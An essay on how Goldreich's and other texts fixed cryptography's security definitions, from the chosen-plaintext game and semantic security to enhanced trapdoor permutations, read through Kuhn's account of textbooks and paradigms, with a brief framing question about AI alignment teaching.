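# How textbooks and graduate courses fixed the definitions of cryptography, and what teaching materials for AI alignment would need to do the same

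## What a security definition is, and what Kuhn said textbooks do

Cryptography is the study of ways to keep messages private and authentic when someone hostile can intercept or alter them. For most of its history it was the craft of making and breaking ciphers. Between 1982 and the early 1990s, a fairly small group of researchers defined mathematically what it means for encryption, signatures and protocols to be secure. These definitions spread through lecture notes and textbooks, and students now meet them in the opening chapters.

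AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, has courses and textbooks, and the people who teach it might hope these will fix its definitions as they did in cryptography. How likely that is depends partly on what textbooks can do. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) held that textbooks record an agreement researchers have already reached, then train newcomers to see the field in that one way. Cryptography is a good case for testing this view because its definitions are precise enough to compare from book to book.

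### The chosen-plaintext game

A scheme for shared-key encryption consists of three algorithms. One picks a secret key at random, another uses the key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and the third uses the key to turn the ciphertext back into the message. This description gives only the type of the object, and a program that outputs every message unchanged also fits it. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2004) advised always keeping an object's type separate from the measure of its quality. His example was a deliberately silly generator of random-looking bits, which takes a 100-bit seed and always outputs 200 zeros. It has the right type, but a test of a single output can be used to distinguish it from real randomness almost always.

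To judge an encryption scheme, we have to decide what an attacker must be unable to do. Preventing the attacker from finding the key is not enough, because a program that sends every message unencrypted never reveals the key. Preventing the attacker from recovering the whole message is better, but a scheme could do that and still leak half of every message, or the one fact that matters, such as whether an order was to buy or to sell. Cryptographers settled on a task that looks very easy for the attacker, who picks two messages, sees one of them encrypted, and has to say which one it is. An attacker who can't do this can't do the harder tasks either.

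The full procedure is a game between two algorithms. The challenger runs the scheme honestly. The adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme within stated limits on its power.

1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The adversary names messages, as many as it likes and one after another, and the challenger returns each of them encrypted under the key.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
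4. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads it encrypts m₀, on tails m₁, and it hands the resulting ciphertext to the adversary without saying how the coin fell.
5. The adversary may ask for further encryptions, including those of m₀ and m₁ themselves.
6. The adversary outputs a guess, 0 or 1. It wins if it has named the message that the challenger encrypted.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack because the adversary chooses the messages (the plaintexts) whose encryptions it sees. The two messages in step 3 must have equal length because a ciphertext normally reveals roughly how long the message was. Otherwise, an adversary could win by submitting a short message and a long one, then using the ciphertext's size to tell which was encrypted.

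A security definition may let the attacker choose messages to be encrypted, even though nobody expects a bank to do this for a stranger. Block ciphers are the components from which much practical encryption is built. Rogaway heard complaints that their security definition was similarly unrealistic, and replied that it was never meant to describe a real attacker. A simple definition that gives the adversary too much power is easier to build on, and it also covers weaker attackers.

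An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and tosses its own coin wins half the time, so only the excess over one half is of interest. The advantage of an adversary A measures that excess:

Adv(A) = 2 · Pr[A wins] − 1

An adversary that guesses at random has advantage 0, and one that always wins has advantage 1. Equivalently, the advantage is the probability that A outputs 1 when the challenger encrypted m₁, minus the probability that it outputs 1 when the challenger encrypted m₀. Written this way, it measures how differently A behaves in the two situations, and most definitions in the field take this form. A negative advantage doesn't make the scheme secure, because an adversary that is usually wrong can reverse its answer.

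### Why encryption cannot always give the same output

Many designers would not have guessed that the game rules out every deterministic scheme, meaning one that always encrypts a given message in the same way under a given key. In step 2 the adversary asks for the encryption of m₀ and keeps the answer. In step 3 it submits m₀ together with any other message m₁ of the same length. It then answers 0 if the challenge matches the ciphertext it kept and 1 otherwise, and it is always right.

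This adversary wins every time. If the challenger encrypted m₀, the ciphertexts match because the scheme is deterministic. If the challenger encrypted m₁, they differ because one ciphertext cannot decrypt to two different messages. The advantage is exactly 1, the attack takes one question and one comparison, and a longer key does not stop it. Outside the game, an eavesdropper on a deterministic scheme can see when someone sends the same message twice. On a channel that carries only a few standard messages, these repeats may reveal all the information being sent.

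In public-key encryption, anyone may know the encrypting key, so the adversary can compute the first ciphertext without asking for it. Public-key encryption therefore has to be probabilistic, with fresh random bits going into each ciphertext, and Rogaway counts this among the ideas that practitioners silently absorbed from theory. There are other ways to prevent the attack besides putting randomness inside the encryption algorithm. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, came to prefer a formulation in which the algorithm is deterministic and takes an initialization vector as input alongside the key and the message. This prevents the attack only as long as the initialization vector changes from one message to the next.

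### How small an advantage is small enough

No scheme with a key of practical length can hold every adversary to an advantage of zero. An adversary can guess the key at random, test the guess against ciphertexts it has asked for, and toss a coin if the guess was wrong. With an n-bit key, its advantage is around 2⁻ⁿ, which is tiny but above zero. Another adversary can try all the keys. It nearly always wins, but it needs about 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key. A usable definition therefore has to allow a tiny advantage and consider only adversaries that run for a feasible number of steps.

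The traditional way of doing so lets n vary as the security parameter, which sets the size of the scheme and the effort needed to attack it. A scheme is then secure against chosen-plaintext attack if every polynomial-time adversary, one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, has negligible advantage in the game. A function ε(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, that is, if for every c > 0 there is an N such that ε(n) < n⁻ᶜ for all n ≥ N. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but n⁻¹⁰⁰ is not.

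Strictly read, this definition does not guarantee security at any particular key length. For example, a function is still negligible if it equals 1 for every n up to a million and 2⁻ⁿ for every larger n. An alternative style, concrete security, replaces the limit with a numerical bound for a scheme of fixed size.

### A reduction, step by step

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical encryption scheme meets the definition. Cryptographers instead prove that the scheme is secure if what it is built from is secure. The proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a successful attack on the thing assumed to be secure.

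A block cipher is a function E that uses a secret key to scramble blocks of n bits reversibly. The best-known example is AES, which has blocks of 128 bits. The standard definition of a block cipher's security, which Rogaway describes, is again a game. A distinguisher D can submit blocks to a box that contains either E with a random key or a random permutation, meaning a one-to-one rearrangement of all possible blocks. D has to output 1 for the cipher and 0 for the permutation. Its advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 when the box contains the cipher minus the probability that it outputs 1 when the box contains the permutation.

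In an encryption scheme built from E, the sender encrypts a one-block message m by picking a random block r, computing E(r) under the key, and combining E(r) with m bit by bit using exclusive-or. The sender sends the result together with r. The receiver, who has the key, recomputes E(r) and removes it to recover m. Because the sender picks a new r each time, encrypting the same message twice almost certainly gives two different ciphertexts, so the attack on deterministic schemes fails. The reduction deals with all attacks, including this one.

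Suppose some adversary A wins the chosen-plaintext game against this scheme with advantage ε, seeing q ciphertexts in total. We construct D, which runs A and plays the challenger. Whenever A requests an encryption, D picks a random r, submits it to the box, and masks the message with the output. When A submits its pair m₀ and m₁, D tosses a coin to choose one and encrypts it the same way. D outputs 1 if A guesses correctly and 0 otherwise.

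If the box holds the block cipher, A is playing exactly the game it is good at, and it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2. If the box holds a random permutation, the mask on the challenge message is almost perfectly random, and A has next to nothing to go on unless the same r happens to come up twice. Its probability of success is then at most 1/2 + q²/2ⁿ. Subtract, and D's advantage against the block cipher is at least

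ε/2 − q²/2ⁿ

So a good attack on the encryption scheme yields a good attack on the cipher, and D takes only slightly longer than A. Therefore, if no feasible distinguisher has an advantage above δ, no adversary of about the same speed has an advantage above 2δ + 2q²/2ⁿ. For a 128-bit block and about four billion encryptions, the last term is about 10⁻¹⁹.

The proof does not show that the block cipher is secure. It reduces the scheme's security to that one question, which many people can investigate by looking for attacks. The proof also covers only the game as written. Someone who can alter ciphertexts in transit can flip a bit of this scheme's output and thereby flip the same bit of the message, and the chosen-plaintext game does not rule this out. Excluding such tampering requires a different game, such as a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary may also have ciphertexts decrypted.

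### Definitions arrive in 1982

Before the early 1980s, designers took a problem, proposed a scheme that seemed to solve it, waited to see whether anyone found an attack, and repaired the scheme when somebody did. They trusted a cipher only because clever people had so far failed to break it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali started from a definition instead. They defined what encryption should achieve as semantic security, which requires that a ciphertext not help any efficient adversary compute anything about the message. They proved this equivalent to quite different-looking conditions, gave a scheme, and showed by a reduction that the scheme met the definition if a certain computational problem was hard. Rogaway tells roughly this story but warns in a footnote that it greatly simplifies what happened. Several earlier papers had prepared the ground, and Manuel Blum, Micali and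 Andrew Yao were doing similar work on random-looking bits at nearly the same time. By 2004 about half the papers at the field's leading conferences belonged to the resulting tradition.

Rogaway argues that people constructed the definitions and could have constructed others. His best evidence is his own experience. In the late 1990s he and three colleagues adapted the 1982 approach to shared-key encryption. At the time he could see only one reasonable way to do it, because Goldwasser and Micali had already taught everyone what the right definition looked like. He later realised that there had been several reasonable ways, and he now favours a different one. He is a participant with views of his own to promote, so this is better evidence of how one leading researcher thought than of how the whole field did. But if a definition is partly a choice, and if, as Rogaway also says, the main measure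 of its worth is how many people use it, the mathematics cannot explain how thousands of people come to make the same choice.

### Kuhn's answer: training by example

Kuhn, who had been a physicist, taught a science class for Harvard undergraduates in the humanities until 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* recounts that the course centred on historical case studies. The old texts upset much of what his own training had led him to believe about science. In 1958–59 he spent a year among social scientists and was puzzled that they disagreed openly and constantly about which problems and methods were legitimate, while physicists and chemists mostly did not. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, and concluded that they disagreed less because they had a paradigm.

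One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses of the word "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. The philosopher K. Brad Wray reduces them to three in the study guide *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*: a solved problem that serves as a template for solving others, a whole theory such as Newton's, and the wider set of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn called the first an exemplar and the third a disciplinary matrix. He considered the exemplar the newest and least understood part of his argument, and it bears most directly on textbooks.

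Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma. For a falling body a student has to write it as mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum as mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope in a form whose resemblance to the others is hard to see. No general rule leads from the law to the right version. Students regularly report that they read the chapter, understood it completely, and then could not do the problems at the end. The difficulty goes away when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Kuhn thought that exercises mainly teach students to see these likenesses, and that the law has little content for a student who has not yet learned to.

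The formula for advantage is a sketch in much the same way. "The probability of outputting 1 in this game minus the probability of outputting 1 in that game" leaves the games unspecified, so the student has to learn which two games to use for a block cipher, a generator, or encryption, and how to wrap a distinguisher around an adversary in each case. Reading the definition of "negligible" does not teach that. In the 1990s Rogaway was certain that there was one reasonable way to define shared-key encryption. This also looks like an example of Kuhn's acquired likeness, with an expert seeing the new problem as another case of the old one.

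Kuhn calls research guided by exemplars normal science. It builds on past achievements that a community accepts for a time as its foundation. These achievements are striking enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he notes that such work seldom aims at major novelty. Researchers often know everything about the result in advance except the fine detail, and the challenge is working out how to reach it.

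### Fields with and without a shared foundation

Kuhn contrasts this with fields that have no agreed foundation. Before Newton, he writes, anyone who published on optics had to rebuild the subject from the ground up, choosing which observations to start from, and responded to rival schools as much as to nature. Similarly, early eighteenth-century research on electricity had almost as many theories as important experimenters, even though most of the experimenters read one another's work. Some treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a side effect, some treated the two as equally basic, and others thought of electricity as a fluid and started from conduction. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, won most of them over, although it could not fully account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. In Kuhn's view, a paradigm has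 to seem better than its competitors, but it never explains everything.

Afterwards, researchers can take the foundations for granted, leave them to the textbook author, and begin where the textbook stops. They publish their findings in short articles that only colleagues can follow, and no longer in books for any interested reader. A scientist who does write a book is more likely to damage their reputation than improve it.

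Education changes as well. In history, philosophy and the social sciences, students read original works alongside their textbooks, so they always see competing answers. Science students, by Kuhn's account, may read almost nothing but textbooks until the third or fourth year of graduate school. He called this training narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps orthodox theology. He thought it was immensely effective at producing people who solve puzzles, but bad at producing people who find a fresh approach. He had titled his paper for a July 1961 Oxford symposium "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research".

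### What textbooks leave out

For Kuhn, a scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with another, and textbooks then have to be rewritten. The new books present the outcome and hide that there was ever a dispute. They include a little history, usually in an introductory chapter or in scattered references to great names, but only the parts that look like contributions to the present. His clearest example is the chemical element. Elementary chemistry texts almost always credit the concept to Robert Boyle, whose seventeenth-century *Sceptical Chymist* does contain a definition close to the modern one. But Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional idea in order to argue that elements do not exist.

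Kuhn thought this had benefits as well as drawbacks. A student who has to learn what the community now thinks it knows gains little from studying abandoned ideas. *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* (2024) describes textbook science, in Kuhn's view, as both a misleading reconstruction of how the results came about and a real force that drives normal science forward. Anyone planning a textbook would want it to drive normal science forward, but on Kuhn's account it may be hard to achieve that without also misrepresenting how the results came about.

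It is unclear how far Kuhn's account applies to cryptography. He drew his cases from the physical sciences. He set mathematics aside because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and he treated medicine, technology and law as different because they exist to meet an external need. Cryptography uses mathematical methods and also meets an external need. Historians have disputed Kuhn's account even for physics and chemistry, but it is specific enough to yield four predictions about a field's textbooks.

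### Four predictions

On Kuhn's account, textbooks should come after agreement. He says that they appear only in the aftermath of a revolution, and that growing reliance on them always accompanies a field's first paradigm. To check this without circular reasoning, one needs to date the agreement from evidence other than the textbooks. Kuhn admitted the same kind of circularity in his book, where a paradigm is what a community shares and a community is the people who share a paradigm. His remedy was to identify the community first, through its conferences, circulating drafts and citations, and then to look at what its members have in common. For cryptography, that means finding out when research papers began to use the definitions of the 1980s without defending them, and comparing that with the dates of the lecture notes and books. It would be a serious problem for Kuhn if an early textbook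 had won the argument for its definitions against live competitors. His account does allow a famous research paper to have done so, since he accepted that works such as Newton's *Opticks* served the purpose of textbooks before textbooks existed.

Books by different authors should also converge on the same definitions and exercises. Kuhn says that all physicists begin with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets, and that their training diverges only as they specialise. The comparison has to cover several books, because a single text with precise definitions and good problems may be the textbook of one school. Kuhn conceded in the postscript that the competing schools of an immature field have their own paradigms.

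If Kuhn is right about how textbooks treat history, cryptography textbooks should omit past disputes or smooth them over. They should leave out the definitions that lost and make earlier researchers seem to have been working on today's problem all along. Rogaway's 2004 essay is a small example of how this happens. Its main text describes a science born in an instant and leaves the forerunners to a footnote. A widely used textbook that set out the rejected definitions and explained why sensible people once held them would be evidence against Kuhn's claim.

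The last prediction is that once the textbooks exist, researchers should not need to argue first principles again. They should cite the standard definition and go straight to their construction, and disputes over what "secure" means should be rare until the paradigm itself is in trouble, when Kuhn expects them to return. This will be the hardest of the four predictions to score, because people can argue for years about the details of a definition while accepting its core idea. Whether to state a bound on the adversary's advantage as a limit or as a number is arguably a dispute about details, while whether the chosen-plaintext game was the right thing to ask for would be a dispute about first principles.

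## Goldreich's Foundations of Cryptography

Oded Goldreich, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, spent about fifteen years turning the definitions of the 1980s into a book. He had worked with Goldwasser and Micali and helped prove several of the results in it. The book grew out of class notes from spring 1989. In 1991–92 he wrote long chapters on one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and zero-knowledge proofs, and then made very little progress. In February 1995 he put the unfinished manuscript online. Goldreich (1995) explained in *Foundations of Cryptography (Fragments of a Book)* that he preferred this to waiting until he had completed the original plan, and warned that he had not proofread any of the chapters carefully. The chapters on encryption, signatures and protocols were empty, so he referred readers to the 1989 notes.

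Goldreich revised the fragments heavily in the autumn of 1999, and Cambridge University Press published them as Volume 1, *Basic Tools*, in June 2001. Volume 2, *Basic Applications*, followed in May 2004 with the missing chapters, twenty-two years after Goldwasser and Micali had defined secure encryption. He had also planned a third volume on more advanced security concerns and on cryptography's influence on the rest of computer science. He writes in the preface to Volume 2 that he dropped it because another of his books already covered that influence and he thought the advanced topics would suit a collection of surveys better.

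### Define first, then build

The preface divides work on any cryptographic problem into two stages. In the definitional stage, the researcher works out what a system should do under attack and states this mathematically. In the constructive stage, the researcher builds a system from simpler tools and proves by a reduction that it meets the definition. For the definition, Goldreich prefers to describe an imaginary ideal system and require the real one to behave like it. He advises against starting from a list of things that must not happen, because any such list will have gaps.

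A definition may limit the adversary's computing power, but it should assume nothing about the adversary's strategy, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer did not think of. Goldreich regards this principle as close to a tautology, and says that schemes whose designers ignore it are usually broken soon. He later defended the approach in an essay against criticism from the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes.

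Every proof in the book depends on an unproven assumption, but Goldreich argues against simply assuming that the scheme we want is secure. We would still need a definition to know what we were assuming, and it is easy to write a definition that nothing can satisfy. Building an example from a better-understood assumption shows that the definition can be satisfied.

Goldreich relies most on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random input. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows how to factor the product efficiently. Nobody can prove that any function is one-way, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Goldreich justifies the assumption by citing the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers, along with conjectures that are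 central to other fields.

### Encryption at lecture 16

He also suggests a plan for a one-semester course of 28 lectures:

| Lectures | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction |
| 2–5 | One-way functions |
| 6–10 | Pseudorandom generators |
| 11–15 | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| 16–20 | Encryption |
| 21–24 | Signatures |
| 25–28 | General protocols |

Eran Tromer was a teaching assistant in Goldreich's course, which used drafts of the book. In *Eran Tromer's Book Reviews*, he admired Volume 1 but found it curious that a book on cryptography left encryption and signatures to a later volume. Encryption comes later partly because the definition of secure encryption uses a concept from the chapter on pseudorandom generators. Goldreich also says at the start of the encryption chapter that its proofs use techniques the reader should have met before. A student on this course spends fifteen lectures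 practising on simpler objects. This is close to Kuhn's account of how exemplars work, although Goldreich chose the order for its logic and mentions no theory of learning.

One of the earliest proofs in the course shows why Goldreich forbids assumptions about an attacker's strategy. Suppose that every efficient algorithm fails to invert a function f on at least a tenth of its inputs. Let F apply f to 100 separate inputs at once, so that inverting F means inverting f a hundred times. An attacker doesn't have to work on the hundred parts independently. If it did, its chance of success would be at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. In *Foundations of Cryptography*, a set of teaching notes for the course, Goldreich (2001) remarks that some people would call the assumption of independence reasonable, and asks what can be called reasonable when it comes to adversaries.

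The valid proof takes any algorithm that inverts F, say, one time in fifty, and assumes nothing about how it works. To invert f on a given value, we put that value in the first of the hundred positions, fill the others with values of f we computed ourselves, and run the algorithm many thousands of times. We repeat this for each of the other positions. A counting argument shows that for at least one position, this method inverts f on about 95 percent of inputs, which contradicts the assumption that everyone fails on a tenth of them.

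### Computational indistinguishability and the hybrid argument

The concept that encryption borrows from the earlier chapters is computational indistinguishability. Goldwasser and Micali introduced it for ciphertexts, and Yao made it general. Take two sequences of probability distributions, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, with one distribution for each value n of the security parameter. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A, the difference

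|Pr[A(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(Yₙ) = 1]|

is negligible in n. The definition needs sequences because an efficient algorithm could have everything about a single fixed distribution built into it.

Distributions can satisfy this definition and still be very different. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches n random bits into 2n has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, while there are 2²ⁿ strings of that length, so a truly random string is almost never one of them. An observer with unlimited time could list all the outputs and use the list to tell them from random strings with very few errors. The definition requires only that no efficient observer can tell the difference.

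Goldreich then asks whether two distributions that look alike in one sample still look alike in many. He proves that they do with the hybrid argument. Suppose an algorithm A receives 100 samples, either all from X or all from Y, and outputs 1 with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Its advantage is 1/10. Let Hⱼ be j samples from X followed by 100 − j samples from Y, so that H₀ is all Y and H₁₀₀ is all X. As we move from H₀ to H₁₀₀ one sample at a time, the probability that A outputs 1 rises by a total of 1/10 over 100 steps, so at least one step must raise it by 1/1000 or more.

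We can turn this into a test B for a single sample z:

1. B picks a number i from 0 to 99 at random.
2. It draws i samples from X, puts z after them, and adds 99 − i samples from Y.
3. It runs A on the result and outputs whatever A outputs.

If z came from X, A has received Hᵢ₊₁, and if z came from Y, it has received Hᵢ. B's advantage is the average of the hundred steps, which is exactly 1/1000. So if nobody can get an advantage of 1/1000 on one sample, nobody can get 1/10 on a hundred.

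Students sometimes object that A was designed for pure inputs and may do something odd when it receives a mixture. Goldreich advises teachers to reply that A is an algorithm, so it does something on every input, and that strange behavior on a mixture only makes the mixture easier to detect.

The argument requires that B can sample efficiently from both X and Y. Goldreich warns that without this the conclusion is false in general. The number of steps must also be at most polynomial in n, because the advantage shrinks by that factor. An advantage of one over a polynomial is still one over a polynomial after this loss, so the loss makes no difference under the asymptotic definition. For a scheme of fixed size, losing a factor of a hundred or a million may well matter.

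### Semantic security in full

In the published definition of semantic security, Xₙ is a random message of any distribution, e is an encryption key chosen at random, and E_e is encryption under that key. The function h stands for what the adversary knows about the message already, and f for what it wants to find out. With an order to a stockbroker, h might give the client's name, and f might be whether the order is to buy or to sell. Goldreich calls a shared-key scheme semantically secure if for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A there is another such algorithm A′ so that, for all message distributions of polynomial length, all polynomially bounded functions f and h, every positive polynomial p and all sufficiently large n,

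Pr[A(1ⁿ, E_e(Xₙ), 1^|Xₙ|, h(1ⁿ, Xₙ)) = f(1ⁿ, Xₙ)]
< Pr[A′(1ⁿ, 1^|Xₙ|, h(1ⁿ, Xₙ)) = f(1ⁿ, Xₙ)] + 1/p(n)

The notation 1ⁿ means a string of n ones, a conventional way to give an algorithm the value of n. A and A′ receive the same information, including the message's length, except that A also receives the ciphertext. The inequality means that the ciphertext barely helps. In the public-key version, A also receives the encryption key.

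Goldreich needs a definition this strong because a designer can't tell in advance which fact about a message will matter to some user. He allows f to be arbitrarily hard to compute, or even uncomputable.

The second definition, indistinguishability of encryptions, is easier to work with. It considers families of circuits C₁, C₂, …, with a separate circuit of polynomial size for each n, which is a way of describing a non-uniform adversary. For every such family, every positive polynomial p, all sufficiently large n, and every two messages x and y of the same polynomial length, it requires that

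|Pr[Cₙ(E_e(x)) = 1] − Pr[Cₙ(E_e(y)) = 1]| < 1/p(n)

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose first that encryptions are indistinguishable, and take any adversary A. We construct A′ by having it generate its own key, encrypt a string of ones as long as the real message, and run A on the result. If A did noticeably better with the real ciphertext, it would do so for some particular message x. We could then build a circuit that contains f(x) and h(x), runs A on any ciphertext it receives, and outputs 1 if A answers f(x). This circuit would distinguish encryptions of x from encryptions of the string of ones, which we assumed to be impossible. Because the adversary is non-uniform, the circuit can have f(x) built in and never has to compute f, which keeps the proof short.

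For the other direction, suppose a circuit distinguishes encryptions of x from encryptions of y with advantage ε. Let the message be x or y with equal probability, let f indicate which it is, and let h output the description of the circuit. An adversary that runs the circuit on the ciphertext gets f right with probability 1/2 + ε/2. Without the ciphertext, no adversary can do better than 1/2, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

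These definitions cover a single ciphertext and an adversary who only listens. A deterministic shared-key scheme can satisfy them, although the chosen-plaintext game rules out every such scheme. This is an exercise in Goldreich's teaching notes. With public-key encryption, security for one message implies security for many. The proof is a hybrid argument that replaces one message at a time. It works because the distinguisher knows the encryption key and can produce the remaining ciphertexts itself, which it can't do when the key is secret.

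Goldreich covers the encryption of multiple messages later in the chapter. He leaves chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext attacks to a part marked as advanced, and the 28-lecture plan includes only an optional overview of that part. A student could therefore finish the course without studying the security game through which many others first learn what secure encryption means.

Goldreich notes that his two definitions differ somewhat from those of 1982, although all the versions are equivalent. He rewrote semantic security so that it compares an algorithm that sees the ciphertext with one that doesn't. This form first appeared in his class notes of 1989, so a teaching document reworded a definition from the research literature as well as passing it on.

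### Simulation

Comparing A with an A′ that has no ciphertext is an example of simulation. If an algorithm without the secret can produce everything the attacker could produce, the attacker has learned nothing. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff developed simulation for zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich explains the idea with a protocol about colouring a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The prover knows how to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and wants to prove that such a colouring exists without revealing it.

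1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, which can happen in six ways, and puts the colour of each point in a locked box.
2. The verifier picks a line.
3. The prover opens the two boxes at its ends.
4. The verifier checks that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have a bad pair of colours, or the prover has cheated in some other visible way. In a graph with 100 lines, the verifier therefore catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/100 per round, which Goldreich calls "pitiful" but noticeable. After 1,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is about 0.00004. The prover must reshuffle the colours before each round, or the verifier could piece the colouring together.

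To show that the verifier learns nothing else, we construct a simulator that does not know a colouring. It guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills the other boxes with anything. If the verifier picks that line, the simulator opens those two boxes. Otherwise it starts again, and it needs about 100 attempts on average. The result looks just like a real round, in which the verifier sees two different random colours and the other boxes stay locked. A real prover can't start again after a bad guess, so the simulator's method doesn't help anyone cheat.

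On a computer, the boxes are replaced by commitment schemes, in which the sender fixes a value without revealing it and cannot change it later. The simulated and real conversations are then only computationally indistinguishable. Graph colouring can encode any NP statement, meaning any statement with a short proof that a computer can check quickly, so the protocol gives zero-knowledge proofs for all of them. Goldreich says people had previously believed this to be false. He uses the case to show why a definition needs a construction, since the definition of zero-knowledge did not make it obvious that interesting examples existed.

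The ideal system in his preface applies the same method to protocols with several participants. In an ideal sealed-bid auction, everyone hands a bid privately to a completely trustworthy person, who announces the winner. A real protocol replaces that person with messages between the bidders. It is secure if, for every efficient adversary controlling some of the bidders, another efficient adversary controlling the same bidders in the ideal auction could achieve the same result. More exactly, the joint outputs of all the participants in the two cases must be computationally indistinguishable. In the ideal auction nobody can see a rival's bid before choosing their own, so the real protocol has to prevent this too, even if its designer never thought of it. The definition does not rule out foolish bids, because bidders can make them in the ideal auction too.

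### Volume 2 and the trapdoor permutations

Goldreich says that writing Volume 1 was fun. He could mostly follow existing texts, reorganising them and adding explanations. Goldreich (2004), in *The Foundations of Cryptography*, says that most of the effort for Volume 2 went into designing constructions and proofs that existing texts had only inspired. He thought even experts might be glad not to have to work from the original research papers. By then the field had accepted these results for well over a decade. He had proved the central theorem on secure protocols with Micali and Avi Wigderson in 1987, but when he worked out a detailed proof for the book, he found that one of the field's basic definitions was too weak.

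The definition was that of a trapdoor permutation, a one-way function that rearranges the elements of a set and that anyone with a secret, the trapdoor, can invert. Yao formulated the concept in 1982 as a basis for public-key encryption, with the RSA cryptosystem as one of the models. In Volume 1 it is a collection of permutations f_α, each acting on its own set D_α, with four efficient algorithms. One picks an index α and its trapdoor, another picks a random element of D_α, a third computes f_α, and the fourth inverts it with the help of the trapdoor. Write S(α; r) for the element that the sampling algorithm produces from random coins r. The security condition is that for every efficient algorithm A,

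Pr[A(α, S(α; r)) = f_α⁻¹(S(α; r))] is negligible.

This is enough for encryption. Goldreich and Rothblum (2012), in *Enhancements of Trapdoor Permutations*, recount that researchers then got used to imagining the simplest case, in which D_α contains all strings of a certain length and the sampling algorithm just outputs its coins. In that case r and S(α; r) are the same, though in general they need not be.

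The difference matters in oblivious transfer, a basic component of secure protocols. A sender holds two secret bits. The receiver should learn one bit of its choice and nothing about the other, and the sender should not learn which bit the receiver chose. In the standard protocol, the sender picks a permutation f_α and keeps the trapdoor. The receiver sends back two elements of D_α. It computes one as f_α(x), so it knows the inverse x, and draws the other with the sampling algorithm. The sender inverts both elements and masks each secret with one hard-to-guess bit of the corresponding inverse. The receiver can remove only the mask made from x.

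But the receiver drew the other element itself, so it also knows the coins r. The definition says nothing about how hard inversion is for someone who knows r. It even allows a sampling algorithm that picks a random x′ and outputs f_α(x′). The outputs of such an algorithm are perfectly good random elements, but its coins reveal x′, which is the inverse, and the receiver can read both secrets. Volume 2 therefore introduced enhanced trapdoor permutations, for which

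Pr[A(α, r) = f_α⁻¹(S(α; r))] is negligible.

In an appendix to Volume 2, Goldreich also claimed that enhanced permutations were enough for non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs. In such a proof, the prover sends a single message, and both sides can read a shared random string. The string supplies coins r₁, r₂, …, each of which determines an element S(α; rᵢ). The prover uses the trapdoor to invert these elements and reveals some of the inverses. A simulator has no trapdoor, so it has to choose x first and then look for coins r that would make the sampling algorithm S output f_α(x). The enhanced definition doesn't guarantee that it can find such coins.

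The cryptographer Jonathan Katz pointed this out. Goldreich responded in *Basing Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge on (Enhanced) Trapdoor Permutations* (2008) with doubly enhanced permutations, for which an efficient algorithm, given α, can produce a pair (x, r) where r looks like ordinary coins and f_α(x) = S(α; r). He blamed the episode on presenting the original idea as a patch to the text and then patching the patch, and took it as a warning against hand-waving arguments.

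The same gap appeared in oblivious transfer with more than two secrets, where Rothblum (2010) found that the standard protocol needs more than enhanced permutations. With three secrets, two must stay hidden together, and the natural proof is a hybrid argument. That argument requires sampling coins along with the matching hidden bit, which the doubly enhanced condition makes possible.

A dishonest prover might also send a function that is not a permutation. Some elements could then have several inverses, and the prover could reveal whichever suited it. Bellare and Yung noticed this danger early on, in *Certifying Cryptographic Tools*, and proposed that the verifier check the function. In 2017 Ran Canetti and Amit Lichtenberg showed that this check depends on how the sampling algorithm behaves when the index is illegitimate, which the definition does not specify. Goldreich and Rothblum added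 an erratum to their article saying that even doubly enhanced permutations may not be enough, and suggested two more conditions.

The abstract definition failed because its author had written it for encryption and other people, including Goldreich, had then used it for other things. RSA was not broken, since suitable versions of it satisfy both enhanced definitions.

### The public list of corrections

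Goldreich keeps a list of errors online for each volume, with the names of the readers who reported them. Volume 2 also ends with twenty pages of corrections and additions to Volume 1. Many of the entries are misprints, but Goldreich (2001), in *The Foundations of Cryptography*, also withdraws results. He had wrongly claimed that a property called strong witness indistinguishability survives when several proofs run in parallel. Roughly, the property means that a verifier cannot tell which of several possible secrets the prover used. The error left one theorem unsupported and another in need of a new proof. The notion had first appeared in early versions of the book, so it had not gone through the usual process in which other researchers build on a published paper.

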